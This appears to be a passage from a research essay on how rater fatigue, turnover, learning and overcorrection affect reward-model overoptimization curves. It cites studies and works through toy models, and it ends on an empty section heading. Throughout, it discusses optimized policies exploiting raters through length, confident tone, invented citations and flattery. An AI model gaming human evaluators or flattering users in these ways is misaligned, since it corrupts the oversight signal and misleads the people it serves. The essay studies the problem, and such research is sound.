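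He proposed estimating how behaviour depends on the policy instead of treating the coefficients as constants. The equivalent for raters is to estimate how w responds to exposure, then derive α and β for each schedule being considered. His argument assumes that people choose their behaviour optimally, which raters may not do, but applying it to raters only requires that their judgments depend on which of the policy's outputs they see.

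Lucas also rejected the hope that coefficients would change slowly enough for forecasts to stay roughly right for a while. He pointed out that a tax surcharge announced as temporary immediately changes how much of their disposable income people spend. Raters could change just as abruptly. If a supervisor tells them that the model has been inventing citations, w may drop that day, without any further optimization or gradual exposure that a smooth curve could follow.

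## Fatigue and changing rater pools

Raters get tired during a session, and a labelling team gains and loses people over the months of a project. These changes would happen whatever the policy did. Their effect on an overoptimization curve depends on whether they add noise, make raters more or less lenient, or change how much an exploit counts towards approval. Researchers have mostly measured fatigue as lost accuracy, which any of the three could cause.

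### How much accuracy fatigue costs

On a short, easy task, very few people get measurably worse. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for annotators whose accuracy declined in CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowd workers sorted small photographs into ten categories. Each worker labelled 200 images in a row, with 10 attention checks mixed in, and average accuracy was 94.9%. Only 18 workers lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first hundred images and the second, and nine of them had passed the attention checks.

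Chance explains some of these drops. If a worker's true accuracy stays at 95%, the difference in their accuracy between two sets of 100 images has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so about one worker in the whole dataset should drop more than 10 points by chance. Less accurate workers would do so more often. Harder images don't explain the drops, because other workers stayed accurate on the same images.

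The individual records don't all look like fatigue either. One worker, who passed nine of the ten checks, fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then returned to their earlier level. Guessing among ten categories would give 10%, so this person probably stopped looking for a minute or two.

Mou and colleagues also cite a much larger effect among professionals. *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) analysed mammogram readings by 197 radiologists. Specificity, the share of normal images that a reader correctly calls normal, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 a.m. and 71.7% between 10 and 12. It rose to 81.39% in mid-afternoon and fell to 73.95% after 4 p.m. The radiologists' ability to find actual lesions did not change significantly.

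The radiologists read test sets in a workshop, and a third of the cases were malignant, far more than in ordinary screening. The conference version, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), reports 197 reading assessments, one per radiologist, so the study compares different people at different hours rather than the same people when fresh and when tired. Alshabibi and colleagues adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but those who started at eleven may have differed from the early starters in other ways. Time of day also doesn't show how long each radiologist had been working.

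Records from everyday practice suggest smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) compared seven readers with themselves across more than 170,000 cases at an English screening centre. The readers called women back for further tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The workshop radiologists changed in the opposite direction, raising more alarms in the late morning. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found higher suspicion scores later in the day across 35,004 scans, but described the effect as small.

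Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist's working week from published data on 117,402 reports and scaled the simulation to the accuracy range of real radiologists. The resulting drift was also small, too small to change which cases their system should hand to the human, so they amplified it for their experiments.

### Tired people often become stricter or more lenient

Much of the radiology evidence concerns how readily a reader calls an image suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgments, separates this threshold from sensitivity, the reader's ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones. A shift in the threshold is a change in leniency, while a loss of sensitivity is closer to noise.

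The distinction has divided research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in how many targets people detect as a long monitoring task goes on. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that detections can fall because either sensitivity or the threshold changes. Easy tasks can't show which one changed, because when observers raise almost no false alarms, a stricter threshold shows up only as missed targets, which looks like lost sensitivity.

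A review, *The vigilance decrement*, describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that avoids this problem. Participants had to say whether a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, lures that named creatures without four legs appeared as often as real targets. Over time the participants grew stricter about saying yes, but their ability to tell targets from lures did not decline. Another review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cites the argument that such shifts explain much of the decrement better than lost sensitivity does.

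A lure is like a crude exploit because it resembles the right answer without being one. If tiredness had made people rely more on resemblance, they would have become worse at telling lures from targets. But the lures were single words, and a rater comparing two long answers has much more text to skip.

Raters' leniency also changes between days. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which items in a collection drawn from research papers were annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the 2026 items in the first batch as annoying and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. The items came in random order, so the shift affected every kind of item alike and mainly distorts comparisons between days.

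### Random errors or surface cues

Fatigue changes the shape of the curve if tired raters give relatively more weight to features they can see at a glance, such as length or a confident tone. This can happen simply because they stop checking the content, even if they like long answers no more than before.

In the one-exploit model with approval uX + wZ, u is the attention raters pay to quality. If a developer has enough labels to average out chance errors, the optimized policy at a given distance d depends only on the ratio w/u. The peak heights below use the same invented harm as before, c = 0.25.

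| Rater | u | w | w/u | Peak at d | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.32 | 4.00 |
| Tired and less consistent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 6.32 | 4.00 |
| Tired and skimming | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The developer needs more labels when the rater is less consistent. The skimming rater reduces the best attainable gain by three quarters, although the exploit's absolute influence has not changed. If half the labels come from rested raters and half from skimmers, the average weights are about 0.75 and 0.5, and the peak height is 2.25. An accuracy figure can't distinguish the two tired raters, because both would make more mistakes.

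Some evidence suggests that fatigue causes errors that are random, or at least unrelated to content. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) tested people's choices about uncertain gains and losses before and after 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work. A control group watched relaxing videos instead. The researchers describe the effect as preferences becoming unstable, which is closer to noise than to a new preference.

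Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of working on autopilot. In a comparison task, a rater with the same habit would keep choosing the response on the left, which would add noise to the data if the developer placed the responses at random.

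The fall in agreement has other possible causes. The later batches coincided with university deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The near-perfect agreement might mean that the students were working side by side and talking, in which case agreement in the early batches overstates how consistent the students were.

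Stock analysts provide the clearest evidence that tired experts fall back on cues. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues found that analysts become less accurate the more forecasts they have already issued that day. They also stay closer to the consensus, and more often reissue their own earlier forecasts and round their numbers. These shortcuts replace fresh judgment, and following the consensus pushes many analysts' errors in the same direction.

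But analysts may leave certain kinds of forecast until the end of the day, which would create a similar pattern without any fatigue. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* raises this objection to much of the field. It looks for decision fatigue among nurses on a Swedish medical helpline, who rate the urgency of each call on five levels, and finds no evidence of it. Case scheduling does not create the same problem there. Hirshleifer himself acknowledges, in NBER's *Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors*, that psychologists dispute whether decision fatigue exists.

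The best evidence would come from ratings of language-model answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people each score 20 pairs of responses from 1 to 100, either as text or as speech. People who read the responses worked faster as they went on, and longer responses got higher scores. Average scores stayed level over the session, so the raters did not become more lenient. Their preference for length could still have grown, because higher scores for long answers could offset lower scores for short ones. The sessions were also short, with roughly 26 minutes of rating for text.

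Other studies find that people rely on surface cues but do not link this to fatigue. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of language-model answers treated density and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were not credible, and their judgments drifted over three rounds. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how answer length affects people's ability to spot errors, but longer answers also took longer to read, so the design cannot separate the effect of length from that of tiredness.

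A direct test would measure whether an answer's length or confidence sways raters more as a session goes on. None of these experiments does this. The existing evidence clearly shows that fatigue makes some people's ratings noisier and changes how lenient others are. Fatigue could plausibly also make raters more susceptible to length or confidence when answers are long, but this is unproven.

### Averaging over rater states

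A dataset contains labels from fresh, tired and distressed raters, usually with no record of which is which. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the preference that a reward model learns as an average over rater states s:

P(A over B) = average over s of P_s(A over B).

In the simplest case of fatigue or a changing rater pool, a fraction f of the judgments come from a shifted state that changes the chance of choosing A by δ. If the chance would otherwise be p₀, the average is p₀ + fδ, and collecting more labels doesn't change it. The shift δ can also vary between prompts. Strain might strongly affect judgments about a grieving user but not about a coding question, so it behaves like susceptibility to a particular kind of response.

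Mixing judgments averages probabilities rather than rewards, which matters even when some of the judgments are just guesses. Suppose a rater judges carefully half the time and guesses the other half. For a reward gap of 4 points, the better response wins 98% of the careful judgments and 50% of the guesses. The average is 74%, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a gap of about 1.05. A gap of half a point shrinks only to about 0.25. Guessing therefore shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones, but it never makes the worse response more likely to win.

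If the share of strained judgments, f, stays constant, an overoptimization law still holds with fixed α and β, because the result is the same as with a single, somewhat biased rater who never changes. The coefficients change when f changes. If strain makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting response, and f grows from 10% to 40% between two rounds of labelling, the average shift grows from 1.5 points to 6. For two responses that would otherwise be tied, the comforting one's reward advantage rises from 0.06 to 0.24.

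Strain could affect the labels in two ways. Workers might carry it over from another job, such as moderating violent content for the same vendor, in which case their past assignments would predict their labels. The prompts in the preference task might also be distressing themselves, and then the share of recent prompts that were distressing would predict the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count it against their hypothesis if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for prompt topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

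So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for an audit, and no one has demonstrated the effect. Most public evidence of strain is about content moderation, with little about people who rank model responses. The audit would give a model 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness, some neutral and some close to what the model would refuse for safety reasons. It would measure how quickly and strongly the responses validate the user's feelings. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an openly available model, to test whether the measurements work. It would not test whether anyone's state of mind caused any differences.

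One of their predictions is that raters' taste for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records of individual raters, which are proprietary. The usual quality check wouldn't reveal the problem either. Developers test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, and if the same strained raters made those comparisons, the model will appear accurate.

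### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A developer can change a dataset's standard without changing the raters, by choosing whose labels to keep. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They looked for annotators who gave conflicting scores to similar prompts. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

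When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so the effects of inconsistency didn't average out as random noise would. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

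Part of the link may come from the scale itself. If someone rates nearly everything close to 100, their repeated ratings can't differ much, so they will look both strict and consistent. Filtering would then select for strictness as much as for reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. The 13-point difference in leniency would cancel in pairwise comparisons if it applied equally to all content. The reactor example is more worrying for overoptimization, because a policy can learn which wording raises approval.

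### Who is in the pool

When a developer assigns comparisons at random, the reward model learns roughly the average of the raters' weights, w. This average can therefore change when the rater pool changes, even if each rater's w stays the same.

Ordinary turnover changes a rater pool's average susceptibility slowly if the people who leave resemble those who stay. Switching to a new vendor can change it in a day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a few vendors and platforms supply much of this work, so large groups of raters share instructions, tools and schedules. They also note that different populations may label at different stages of training. A new vendor's raters could differ in average susceptibility just because they are instructed to reward thorough answers.

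Expert raters should be less susceptible to exploits that take knowledge to detect. A pharmacist is less likely than a layperson to be impressed by a wrong dose stated confidently, but may be just as open to flattery. Experts also tend to get harder prompts, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the new raters from that of the new prompts.

Broukhim and colleagues took their text from PRISM, a collection of conversations whose participants had rated the responses. Their new text raters gave average scores within half a point of the original raters' on the 100-point scale. This is good evidence that the two groups were equally lenient, but two groups can have the same average even if one weighs length twice as heavily as the other.

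Raters who consult an AI tool bring its weaknesses into the pool. In the same study, GPT-4o scored the text responses about 10 points higher than the original participants did, so raters who copied its scores would at least become more lenient. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, participants who judged a language model's answers generally accepted them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) proposes that people may correct fewer labels prefilled by an AI when a correction takes extra work, and that the first few items may determine how much they trust the rest.

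If 30% of the labels come from a tool with a susceptibility of 2, and the rest from people with a susceptibility of 1, the average is 1.3. In the one-exploit model, this lowers the peak from 1.00 to 0.59. Everyone who uses the same tool shares its errors, unlike a group of people with separate habits. An update to the tool can also change all its users' judgments on the same day.

### Replacing half the pool between two checkpoints

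Suppose a developer has trained a policy against a reward model frozen at w = 1 and asks human evaluators to rate four checkpoints. As before, an evaluator with susceptibility w gives an average approval of d(1 + w). The original evaluators have w = 1. After they rate the second checkpoint, the developer replaces half of them with experts who ignore the exploit (w = 0). Both groups give the starting policy the same score.

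| d | Original evaluators | Experts | Average of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | not yet hired | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | not yet hired | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Approval rises in a straight line for each group. The pooled average curves because half the weight in the last two points comes from raters who were absent for the first two. Fitting the best-of-n law as in the earlier examples gives α = 2.25 and β = 0.20, and predicts that approval will peak near d = 5.6, although neither group's approval has a peak.

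In this example, the pooled curve happens to bend at d = 2, where true quality peaks, because of when the developer hired the experts. If the developer had hired them one checkpoint later, the bend would have come later, with no change in the policy. If the new raters had been more susceptible than the people they replaced, with w = 2, pooled approval would have been 7.5 and 10.0 at the last two checkpoints, and the curve would have bent upwards while true quality fell back to zero.

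### Replacement and learned resistance

Turnover does more harm when experience has made the raters warier. If newcomers with a susceptibility of 1 replace half of a pool whose susceptibility has fallen to 0.5, the average rises to 0.75. For a new reward model trained only on labels from this mixed pool, the highest attainable gain drops from 4.00 to 1.78, and the peak moves from d = 6.32 to d = 3.14. A developer who kept optimizing to d = 5, which was safe with the old team, would get a gain of 1.16 instead of 3.82. Labels from the departed raters still contribute their resistance to a reward model trained on them, unless the developer discounts those labels.

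Steady turnover can be added to the recovery rule, in which exposure competes with forgetting. If a share h of the raters leaves per unit of time and newcomers start at w = 1, the average follows

dw/dt = (b + h)(1 − w) − azw,

and settles at

w = 1/(1 + az/(b + h)).

Rater departures have the same effect as faster forgetting. With a = 0.25b and z = 2, the settled average rises from the earlier 0.67 to 0.80 if people leave as fast as they forget (h = b), and to 0.89 if they leave three times as fast. This can happen even if each remaining rater stays as wary as before, because a growing share of the labels comes from people who have barely seen the exploit.

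A developer can keep some of what experienced raters have learned by writing it down. If these raters have noticed that the model invents citations, an instruction to check citations can make new raters less likely to be fooled from their first day. But written instructions cover only the exploits that someone has described, and a rater who has grown suspicious of a certain tone may not be able to explain why.

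Turnover helps if exposure makes raters more susceptible to an exploit. If we reverse the sign of the exposure term and keep the same numbers, turnover at h = b lowers the settled susceptibility from 2.00 to 1.33, because raters leave before their susceptibility has fully risen.

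## Whether raters learn to see through a model's tricks

Rater turnover can erase resistance to a model's exploits only if raters develop that resistance. People grow warier of a model that has misled them, sometimes within half an hour. But a rater can distrust a model in general and still fall for a particular exploit, and the overoptimization curve changes only if raters become more or less susceptible to that exploit.

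### A quiz with an unreliable adviser

The most direct evidence comes from a persuasion experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 1,242 participants, all recruited in the United States, 888 took a ten-question quiz and 354 tried to influence the quiz takers' answers. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a partner, either one of the human persuaders or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned a bonus of £10, twice the standard payment.

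Every question had two options. Some were trivia, and some were forecasts of things like share prices. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as Neil Armstrong and "Lassie Armstrong" for the first person on the moon.

An answer counted as compliant if it matched what the partner had argued for. Over the whole quiz, compliance was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with humans. Compliance with Claude started about 13 points higher and fell by about 1.0 point per question, while compliance with humans stayed flat. On that trend, the gap was about 4 points by the tenth question.

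Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3 and 559 new participants, replacing the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The repeat had no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment. The changes in the table are in percentage points, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Humans |
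|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over humans at the first question | about 13 | about 7 | – |
| Change per question, all arguments | −1.0 | −0.8 | n.s. |
| Change per question, arguments for wrong answers | −1.58 | −1.29 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Change per question, arguments for right answers | −0.45 (n.s.) | −0.43 (n.s.) | +0.24 (n.s.) |
| Compliance before and after confidently resisting a wrong argument | 72.6%, 60.5% | 67.0%, 57.4% | 60.0%, 59.1% (n.s.) |

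The last row covers participants who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while their partner argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, those paired with the language model followed it less often. These participants probably know more than average and might have complied less anyway, but that would also be true of those with human partners, whose compliance barely changed.

Participants received no feedback during the quiz, and Liu and colleagues revealed the correct answers only in the debriefing at the end. Participants could therefore learn about their partner only by checking its claims against their own knowledge. On 12 of the 54 possible questions, more than 90% of the people working alone chose the right answer, so a partner who argued for a wrong one was easy to spot.

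The decline was large relative to Claude's initial influence. A straight line fitted to the results for wrong answers falls from about 53% compliance at the first question to 39% at the tenth. People who worked alone got 30% of their answers wrong, so Claude's contribution fell from roughly 23 percentage points to 9.

### Distrust and discernment

Compliance fell clearly only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Participants could have learned to tell its good arguments from its bad ones, but general distrust could produce much the same pattern. Suppose some participants follow Claude on every question at first, then ignore it and rely on their own knowledge, which is right 70% of the time. Their compliance drops from 100% to 70% when Claude argues for the right answer, and from 100% to 30% when it argues for the wrong one. If this shift caused the whole decline of 1.58 points per question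 for wrong answers, compliance with right answers should fall by 0.68 points per question. The measured decline for right answers was 0.45, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out 0.68.

The two explanations have different consequences for preference labelling. A labeller usually compares two responses from the same model. Distrust of that model lowers the labeller's scores for both responses equally, so it cancels out like any other uniform change in leniency. The label changes only if the labeller gives less weight to something that one response has more of, such as an unwarranted tone of certainty.

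Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words like "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders, and that these words statistically accounted for part of its lead. But they analyzed the quiz as a whole, so we can't tell whether participants had become less susceptible to such words by the tenth question.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers did not plan the analyses of question order in advance. The study took participants 29 minutes on average, and they answered questions rather than choosing between responses. They also knew from the start that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". About half of the partner's arguments were for wrong answers, which is probably a much higher rate of deception than a labeller would meet early in a training run.

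Claude could see earlier messages in the chat, but it also was not trained on which arguments had stopped working. A policy under optimization would shift towards arguments that still worked, or towards another exploit.

### Telling machine text from human text

Research on recognizing AI-written text measures discernment more directly, because a reader who becomes suspicious of everything does no better. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages. In each pair, one passage was by a human author and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same source text in the same style. Participants said which passage read more easily, which one a human had written, and how sure they were. In the training condition, participants saw the correct answer after every pair. The other participants saw their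 results only at the end.

Participants who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, enough to more than double over the session. Accuracy in the other group didn't improve. When participants in that group were most confident, they were right less than half the time, and a few were wrong on almost every pair because they kept applying a mistaken rule.

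One mistaken rule was that the easier text must be the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when the human passage was the one a participant found easier to read. With feedback, they were only 3.4 times higher, which makes the cue's influence about 40% weaker on the log-odds scale. This comes close to directly measuring a fall in w, although the cue influenced participants' guesses about authorship, not their approval.

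Experience outside the laboratory might have the same effect. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked freelancers to judge whether English articles came from a person or a language model, without telling them which ones they got wrong. Four freelancers who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five who often used them for writing caught 93% and rarely flagged a human article. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised.

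The frequent users' success without feedback in the experiment is consistent with the Czech result. Someone who edits ChatGPT's output every day knows who wrote it, so they see thousands of correctly labelled examples. But Russell and colleagues did not follow anyone from novice to expert. They noticed that one frequent user performed almost perfectly, then hired four more people with similar backgrounds, so talent or professional skill may explain part of the gap. In the Czech study, how often people used AI did not predict accuracy in either group. But that measure covered any kind of use, and perhaps people learn to recognize AI text only by working closely with it.

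Raters already know that a model wrote both responses, so recognizing machine text doesn't directly help them. These studies matter because they show that people can learn to interpret stylistic marks differently, though a rater who has learned to spot a mark may still like it.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

Unlike either kind of study, Google's research on search advertising lasted long enough to show how people learn over months. A misleading ad resembles an exploit because it gets a click without giving the user anything of value. Users who see enough of these ads click less.

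Measuring this is difficult because the number of clicks also depends on the season and on changes to the advertisements. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) isolated the learning by showing two groups of users different advertisements, typically for about three months, and then showing both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had seen before. To follow learning as it happened, they compared the long-exposed users each day with a fresh sample of users who had mostly seen the ordinary advertisements.

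After each of ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve was roughly exponential, and one learning rate fitted all ten cases reasonably well. The effect was strong enough on smartphones that Google cut the number of advertisements there by about half over two years.

The recovery rule in the one-exploit model produces a curve of this type. If raters start at w = 1 and the exploit level z stays constant, their susceptibility after time t is

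w(t) = w* + (1 − w*) exp(−(b + az)t),

where w* is the level at which they settle. The rule does predict slightly faster learning with heavier exposure, while Google's curves shared a single rate. With a = 0.25b, however, the rates for z = 1 and z = 2 differ by only a fifth, which would be hard to see in noisy data. So the advertising evidence supports the general shape of the rule but can't confirm its details.

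Hohnhold and colleagues measured averages over many users, and a smooth average doesn't mean each person learns gradually. If every rater has the same chance each day of suddenly noticing a trick, the average susceptibility also falls exponentially. The pool would then contain some raters who have seen through the trick and others who haven't.

Learning can be much faster when a mistake is obvious. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com in which a button that used to open the Outlook website opened a mail application instead. Everyone who clicked saw at once that the wrong thing had opened. Users kept clicking at first, but the extra clicks fell rapidly each day.

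### Length, formatting and flattery

There is less evidence about the exploits that matter most for language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has votes from the same people over long periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses these votes to show that voters became harsher towards models that had not changed. Among voters active for at least a month, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by about 1.9 percentage points a month for the same pair of models.

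These voters raised their standards without becoming better judges. When they chose one of the two answers, they picked the stronger model's about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. If they had stopped falling for surface features, the stronger model should have won more often, at least where the weaker one relied more on those features. So the trend mainly looks like voters becoming less lenient, which would have little effect on a reward model trained only on which answer won.

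Practice at voting also doesn't seem to be the main cause. The rise was still 1.5 points a month after adjusting for how many votes a person had already cast, and later newcomers were pickier on arrival than earlier ones. Perhaps people were comparing the old models with better ones they had used elsewhere.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studied Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in October 2024. Of the many style and language features examined, bold text and vocabulary variety had the most stable association with votes. The paper also tested whether such associations differ between short and long conversations, but conversation length doesn't measure a voter's experience. It is unclear how much of the association with votes counts as exploitation, since bold text may help readers find what they need. Earlier work on Chatbot Arena could not determine whether style was a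 bias or a real sign of quality.

Flattery clearly appeals to people at first. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated responses from a sycophantic model, which affirmed whatever they had done, as 9% higher in quality than those from a model that did not. They also reported being 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again.

People still tend to prefer a sycophantic model after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen model understood them best, but no more likely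 to say that it gave the most useful advice. Three short conversations can't show whether the appeal would fade over months. But their reasons suggest that they enjoyed the flattery for its own sake, in which case teaching them to recognize it might change little.

### What learning depends on

Raters need some way to discover that an answer they liked was bad. The Czech participants found out from feedback and did not improve without it. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could use their own knowledge, and visitors to msn.com saw the wrong program open. A labeller who compares two answers about drug interactions and moves on to the next pair may have none of these. If no one later tells the labeller that the preferred answer was dangerous, the labeller can fall for the same exploit hundreds of times without learning to recognize it.

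Some exploits are much easier to notice than others. A programmer who runs a suggested function sees it fail within seconds, but an invented citation looks real until someone looks it up. If raters notice an exploit in only a tenth of the responses that contain it, and learn only from those, the effective value of a in the recovery rule is a tenth as large. For a = 0.25b and z = 2, susceptibility then settles at 0.95 instead of 0.67, so the raters barely recover.

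Raters also need the exploit to come with a cue that stays the same long enough for them to learn it. Russell and colleagues' experts relied heavily on words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". In Liu and colleagues' study, a later Claude model counted an average of 5.3 repeated rhetorical habits per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for humans. This repetition may have made Claude's persuasion easier to recognize. About 91% of Claude's partners correctly identified it as an AI, but that alone may not explain why their compliance with wrong arguments fell over the quiz. Half of the people with a human partner mistakenly thought it was an AI, and compliance did not fall even among them.

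Raters' cues can stop working when the model changes. One of the five experts, who relied more than the others on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 97% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 80% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another, misled by informal writing, caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers asked o1-pro to make its articles more human, this expert caught none of them. The other three experts did much better, so the majority vote stayed almost as accurate. A reward model trained on each rater's separate labels would still have these two experts' mistakes in its training data.

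During optimization, the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raters reward. Raters therefore learn best to catch exploits that are hard to disguise and take little effort to check.

### When raters overcorrect

A rater who learns that a feature often appears in bad answers may start to penalize it in good answers too. Novices in Russell and colleagues' study flagged many human-written articles as AI because they took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of it. Experts also flagged human articles. The one who struggled with Claude flagged 30% of them in that round, and another flagged 23% of those mixed in with the disguised o1-pro articles.

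Google's users overcorrected in a similar way. In the final stage of the experiments, both groups saw the same advertisements, but people who had previously seen worse ones ignored some that others found worth a click. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, concluded that willingness to click depends on the quality of the advertisements people have already viewed or clicked. Users had learned about advertisements as a category, so their experience with bad ones made them less likely to click good ones.

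In the one-exploit model, a rater who overcorrects has a negative w. If the exploit is an overconfident tone, the optimizer then makes the policy sound less sure than it should. Both coefficients of the law, α and β, depend on w only through its square, so a rater with w = −0.5 produces the same curve as one with w = 0.5, and a rater with w = −1 does as much damage as one who never learned anything (w = 1). If a campaign against overconfidence moves raters from w = 1 to w = −1.5, the best attainable gain falls from 1.00 to 0.44.

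This symmetry comes from the model's assumption that too much caution is as harmful as too much confidence, which won't hold for every exploit. The recovery rule never takes w below zero, so it leaves out overcorrection. A developer who measures only how often raters fall for the exploit would also miss overcorrection, because a rater with a negative w does very well on that measure. The error appears only when raters judge good answers that carry the same mark.

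Overcorrection does more damage when the feature raters learn to distrust is usually a sign of a good answer. Real citations, for example, usually make an answer better. Raters who have seen many invented citations might start to prefer answers with none, and a policy trained on their labels would stop giving useful references. Raters who check the citations can still reward real ones, but each comparison takes them longer.

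### Resistance without practice

Resistance can also fade. Hohnhold and O'Brien found that users could become more or less willing to click depending on the quality of what they saw, so a period of better advertisements can undo learned avoidance. Users are learning something new rather than forgetting, which is reasonable if the advertisements have improved. In raters, this loss of resistance would be a problem if the policy dropped an exploit for a while and later resumed it.

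The recovery rule includes plain forgetting through b. Suppose raters have settled at w = 0.67 and the exploit then disappears, so that z = 0. Their susceptibility returns towards 1 along

w(t) = 1 − 0.33 exp(−bt).

Raters lose half of their resistance after a time of 0.69/b, when w has risen to 0.83. They took 0.46/b to gain half of it, so in this example they lose resistance more slowly than they gain it. If the developer now optimized quickly against these raters, the best attainable gain would be 1.44, compared with 2.25 when they were most resistant.

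Successful training can itself cause this, because wary raters stop rewarding the exploit, the policy then uses it less, and raters who rarely see it have little reason to keep looking for it. How quickly real raters would forget depends on b, which none of these experiments measured. Liu and colleagues list the lack of follow-up after the quiz as a limitation of their study.

A developer could keep raters in practice by mixing old examples of the exploit into their work. With the same values of a and b, an average exposure of z = 0.5 would hold w at 0.89. Holding w at 0.67 would take z = 2, as much exposure as the raters had when the exploit was common. Feedback on each example would presumably raise a, so fewer examples would be enough.

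## Whether exposure makes raters easier to exploit

Exposure can also make raters more susceptible. They may come to expect an exploit, believe a claim because they have seen it before, or stop looking for errors they rarely see. In the one-exploit model, this effect is called entrenchment, and when d is large enough, susceptibility has no resting value. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, however, people followed Claude's wrong arguments less often as the quiz went on.

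Much of the evidence comes from studies of people who use chatbots repeatedly. Different studies measure approval (how highly people rate a response), accuracy (how often their judgments are right), reliance (how readily they follow a model's advice), or attachment (how much they would miss the model). Only a rise in approval of bad responses is direct evidence of entrenchment, because someone can grow attached to a chatbot and still recognize its bad advice.

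### A month with a friendlier chatbot

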